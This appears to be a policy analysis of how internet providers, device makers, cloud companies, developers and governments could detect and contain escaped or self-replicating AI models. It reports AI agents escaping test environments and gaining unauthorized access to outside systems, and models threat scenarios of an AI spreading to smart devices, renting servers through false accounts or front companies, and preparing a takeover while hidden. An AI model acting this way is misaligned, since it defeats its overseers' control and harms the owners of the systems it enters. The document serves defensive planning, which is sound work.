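Internet providers can see how much data a home receives and where it comes from. Anthropic suggested that they look for unusual traffic, such as downloads of several gigabytes to a streaming box, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Download size alone is a weak signal, because a compressed model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, roughly as much as a high-definition film. Providers would also have to consider the sender.

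Once a provider finds an infected home, it can use the kind of quarantine that worked well against Mirai. The main cost is staff to help customers whom the quarantine cuts off from most of the internet. If each case took $10 of staff time, clearing two million homes would cost $20 million. The provider would pay this, but much of the benefit would go to the people the botnet would have attacked next. Few providers are therefore likely to do the job thoroughly unless governments require it or pay for it.

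Device makers can act earlier. Britain's product security law, the PSTI Act, bans easily guessable default passwords on connected devices. Better passwords cost a manufacturer very little, but they don't help when the software has a flaw. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Scripps News that owners of many cheap devices can't repair such flaws and have to replace the device.

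The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act goes further. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell products with secure default settings and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifespan if that is shorter, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. For now, their main duty is to report. Since 11 September 2026, they have had 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe security incident has occurred. National market surveillance authorities enforce the law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*.

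The duty to report covers devices already on the market, but most of the other requirements don't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them (Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*). A TV box bought in 2026 could therefore stay in use into the 2030s without its maker ever having to provide a security update.

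Reports about single flaws may also be less useful against worms like the one Guan and colleagues built, which didn't depend on any particular flaw. Defenders would have to fix many flaws at once, or isolate the devices they can't fix.

Software updates deserve special attention because one company may send them to millions of computers. The company can check each update before release and send it to a small share of customers first. This delays urgent fixes, but it is much less work than repairing 8.5 million computers, as CrowdStrike's customers had to. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives an attacker's takeover of the channel for security updates as an example of an incident that European manufacturers must already report. But this duty is little help if the manufacturer is working with the criminals, as Google says Videostrong was.

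Schneier objects that measures like these excuse AI companies from responsibility. He wants them to be liable for harm their products cause, and he says people can always turn computers off. Liability might well make developers more careful. But switching off a company's servers is much easier than switching off two million TV boxes, and the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that nobody has found a robust way to build in safeguards that would stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm. That leaves much of the work to internet providers and device makers, regardless of who is liable.

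### What developers can see on their own chips

A developer can keep transcripts of what its AI agents do, and it knows which programs are using its chips. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic announced that it had found three similar incidents by reviewing its own transcripts. In each, Claude had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

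After finding another incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

People could not have done this review themselves. At five minutes per transcript, reading 9.2 million would take about 767,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work. If Claude used 20,000 tokens on each, at an assumed $5 per million tokens, the review would have cost about $920,000, a small sum for Anthropic. Acting on an alarm can cost much more, because the developer may have to stop valuable work while it investigates. OpenAI's staff received an alert in June and let the evaluation continue.

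Anthropic's records showed what had happened but didn't prevent it. A developer also can't see what other companies' models do elsewhere.

Protecting model weights is a separate job. A 2024 report from RAND, a research organization, defines five security levels, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest meant to withstand the most capable governments' top-priority operations. The middle level is meant to stop criminal gangs and employees who turn against the company. A misaligned AI working inside its developer resembles such an employee, though it may be much faster. Higher levels require developers to restrict who and what can access the weights, which slows down research. Developers also use their own scales. Anthropic's Risk Report sets out the company's protection levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, and covers weight security in an appendix.

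None of this protects against models whose weights are already public, including every model that copied itself in the experiments on spreading between machines.

### Knowing where the large clusters are

A government could keep a register of large clusters, with their owners and main users, so that officials know whom to phone in an emergency. The information should be easy to collect, since owners already have it and research groups such as Epoch AI estimate much of it from outside. But a register would show only where the chips are and who is responsible for them. The owner would still have to find out whether an AI was misusing them.

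American policy has moved toward tracking chips, mainly to keep them from China. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defense bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, wants every chip that leaves the United States tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to. The bills are not yet law. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026)). The approval process could have given officials a partial list of large clusters abroad.

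Congress may soon do more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had heavily influenced their vote. It adds that it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR researchers began work at Anthropic in October. They have company computers and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

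They can also talk to staff, which might have helped at OpenAI, where the people handling the early July security incident didn't know about the agents' message board. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

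Anthropic can easily afford six salaries, but six people may not be enough. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs called the arrangement a real step but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established practice.

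The independence of evaluators is also a concern. Anthropic has named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter from a group of evaluators opposing such commercial ties.

OpenAI said in October that it was still finalizing its contracts with outside assessors. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, it had just fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, the evaluators will miss things that aren't in any document.

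These commitments are voluntary, and so is the White House accord of September 2026, in which the largest American AI companies agreed to have outside auditors. An evaluator can publish a warning, but the company still decides whether to stop.

### Checking who rents the servers

Cloud companies can check customers' identities when they open accounts and then watch for unusual use, such as a small shop that has never used a GPU starting a server with eight H100s. Identity checks cost money and may drive honest customers to less careful competitors. Staff must also spend time investigating alerts, even though most unusual use has an innocent explanation.

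The effects of identity checks and alerts multiply. Suppose an AI opens ten false accounts a month, each lasts two months, and each rents one server with eight H100s. It will have about 20 servers at any time, or 160 H100s. If identity checks halve the number of accounts it can open, it will have 80. If alerts also halve the time each account lasts, it will have 40. Both measures would be less effective against an AI with a convincing front company that paid its bills and used about the same amount of computing every month.

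The American government has proposed identity checks for cloud customers, but only foreign ones. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would also require reports of large AI training runs and place obligations on foreign resellers. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The government doesn't treat cloud rental as an export, and the bill would let it regulate remote access to controlled chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill still needs the Senate's approval. Another bill, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)).

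Companies that deal in advanced chips must already look out for customers who might be training AI for Chinese military intelligence, even through a cloud company, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce a broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the law firm Pillsbury wrote in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect.

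These rules mainly cover foreign customers and training, so almost none of them would apply to a misaligned AI that posed as a software company in Ohio and rented 40 H100s to run an already trained model. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't apply either, because it regulates the security of products, not who may rent a server.

### Why computing thresholds miss small models

Some AI rules apply only above a certain amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training to identify models that may pose a systemic risk.

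Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the threshold. A model with 30 billion weights would reach the threshold only if it were trained on about 56 trillion tokens. Yet Anthropic projects that models of that size may match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

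Lowering the threshold enough to stop the harmful campaigns Puri studied would also disrupt a lot of legitimate business and research. He found that ordinary jobs such as spam detection, call transcription and predicting the structure of proteins each needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. The stricter limits would be hard to enforce too, since he found that enough chips for any of the campaigns cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

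Regulators could instead look at what a model can do. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic suggested covering models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, along with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. Testing capabilities could catch a dangerous small model, but someone would also have to test many harmless ones, and the leaderboard Puri used listed more than 5,000 models.

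Watching clusters can also miss a misaligned AI. If an AI has already copied its weights to household PCs or rented servers, its developer can stop the original and still not know where the copies are. People can also download an open-weight model and run it without a large cluster. After an escape, internet providers and cloud companies therefore have to do most of the searching.

### Are a few clusters cheaper to watch?

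Data centers are much cheaper to monitor per unit of computing power. At $10 per home, removing an AI from two million TV boxes would cost $20 million and deprive it of the equivalent of 40 H100s, or $500,000 per H100. Anthropic's search cost an estimated $920,000 and covered much of the testing and training activity of a company that was using more than a million H100-equivalents, which is less than a dollar for each. Continuous monitoring could cost 1,000 times as much and still be far cheaper per H100 than clearing the TV boxes.

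However, this comparison leaves out that attackers can use the boxes to disrupt websites and hide their location. Cleaning them would be useful even if no AI ever tried to take over. Varun Chandrasekaran, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told AFP that people using AI to improve their hacking are currently a bigger threat than AIs going rogue (*Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*, 2026).

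Monitoring clusters is limited more by attention and permission to look than by money. Even a small number of clusters can produce a lot of activity to understand. OpenAI had relatively few places to watch in 2026 and still took 69 days to work out what its agents were doing. Outsiders can often find infected devices without anyone's permission, as Synthient and XLab did with Kimwolf, but they can't see inside a developer's cluster unless the developer lets them in.

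### Where one more team would help most

Suppose a government can pay for one more monitoring team. Assume an AI inside a cluster needs six months to prepare a takeover, and people have a 5 percent chance of discovering it each month. The AI would have a 74 percent chance of staying hidden for all six months. If the new team raised the monthly chance of discovery to 10 percent, the AI's chance of staying hidden would fall by about 20 percentage points, to 53 percent.

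Each number in the table is the assumed reduction, in percentage points, in the AI's chance of success. A team helping internet providers and a team checking cloud customers are assumed to be equally effective, each against an AI that depends on the machines that team watches. A third team, which passes warnings between companies, is assumed to be half as effective but useful in every case.

| The new team's work | If endpoints matter most | If clusters matter most | If scattered capacity matters most | Average |
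|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping internet providers clean homes | 20 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Watching developers' clusters | 4 | 20 | 4 | 9.3 |
| Checking cloud customers | 1 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| Passing on warnings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The cluster team gets some credit in the other columns because an AI caught at its developer can't later infect homes or rent servers. If all three views are equally likely, passing on warnings comes out slightly ahead. The cluster team becomes the better choice once the government puts the chance that clusters matter most above 37.5 percent. Either of the other specialist teams becomes the better choice when the chance that its own view is right exceeds about 44 percent, if the remaining probability is split evenly.

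This result depends on the guess that passing on warnings would be half as effective as specialist work. A direct warning from Hugging Face might have saved OpenAI four days in July 2026, but OpenAI's staff had first noticed something wrong about eight weeks earlier. If passing on warnings were worth 6 points instead of 10, all three specialist teams would score higher on average, with the cluster team first.

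The benefit also depends on how much monitoring defenders already do. A second cluster team that raised the monthly chance of discovery from 10 to 15 percent would reduce the AI's chance of staying hidden by about 15 points, compared with 20 points for the first team.

A few cooperative internet providers, by contrast, would achieve little by themselves. If a replicator doubles every five days and is as easy to remove as Mirai was, raising the share of infected homes in quarantine from 10 to 20 percent would only lengthen the botnet's doubling time from about 19 days to 22. Raising it from 60 to 70 percent would make the botnet shrink. The 20 points in the table are therefore realistic only if many other providers already take part.

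Protecting logins better also helps under all three views, because a stolen login can give access to an office network, a developer's systems or a cloud account. Shorter sessions and second approvals have little downside beyond some annoyance for employees.

The legal basis for sharing warnings in the United States is less secure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Congress has extended the law only until 11 December 2026, although the House's version of the defense bill would extend it through 2035.

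### What should shift the effort

Defenders would have the clearest reason to shift effort toward household devices if a small model could replicate itself from start to finish on the kind of device it runs on. Tom's Hardware points out that none can yet do this reliably. A success against devices with ordinary protection would be more worrying than another against devices deliberately left open. If security companies began finding model weights in malware on gaming PCs, governments should make the shift quickly, because those PCs are much more powerful than TV boxes.

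RepliBench scores could help defenders decide which work is most urgent, because Black and colleagues test different stages of replication separately. If models scored better at obtaining resources, cloud companies would need stricter checks, particularly if models began to pass the identity checks they failed in 2025. If they scored better at stealing weights, developers would have reason to strengthen security, and if they scored better at persisting on a machine, removing them quickly would become more important.

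Evidence that an AI had survived a deliberate attempt to remove it from its developer's systems would justify immediately moving people to monitor clusters. So would a growing gap between the best models and those that fit on ordinary hardware, since an AI would then lose more by leaving the clusters. If open-weight models caught up with the best private ones, protecting private weights would achieve less, and some of that effort should go to internet providers and cloud companies.
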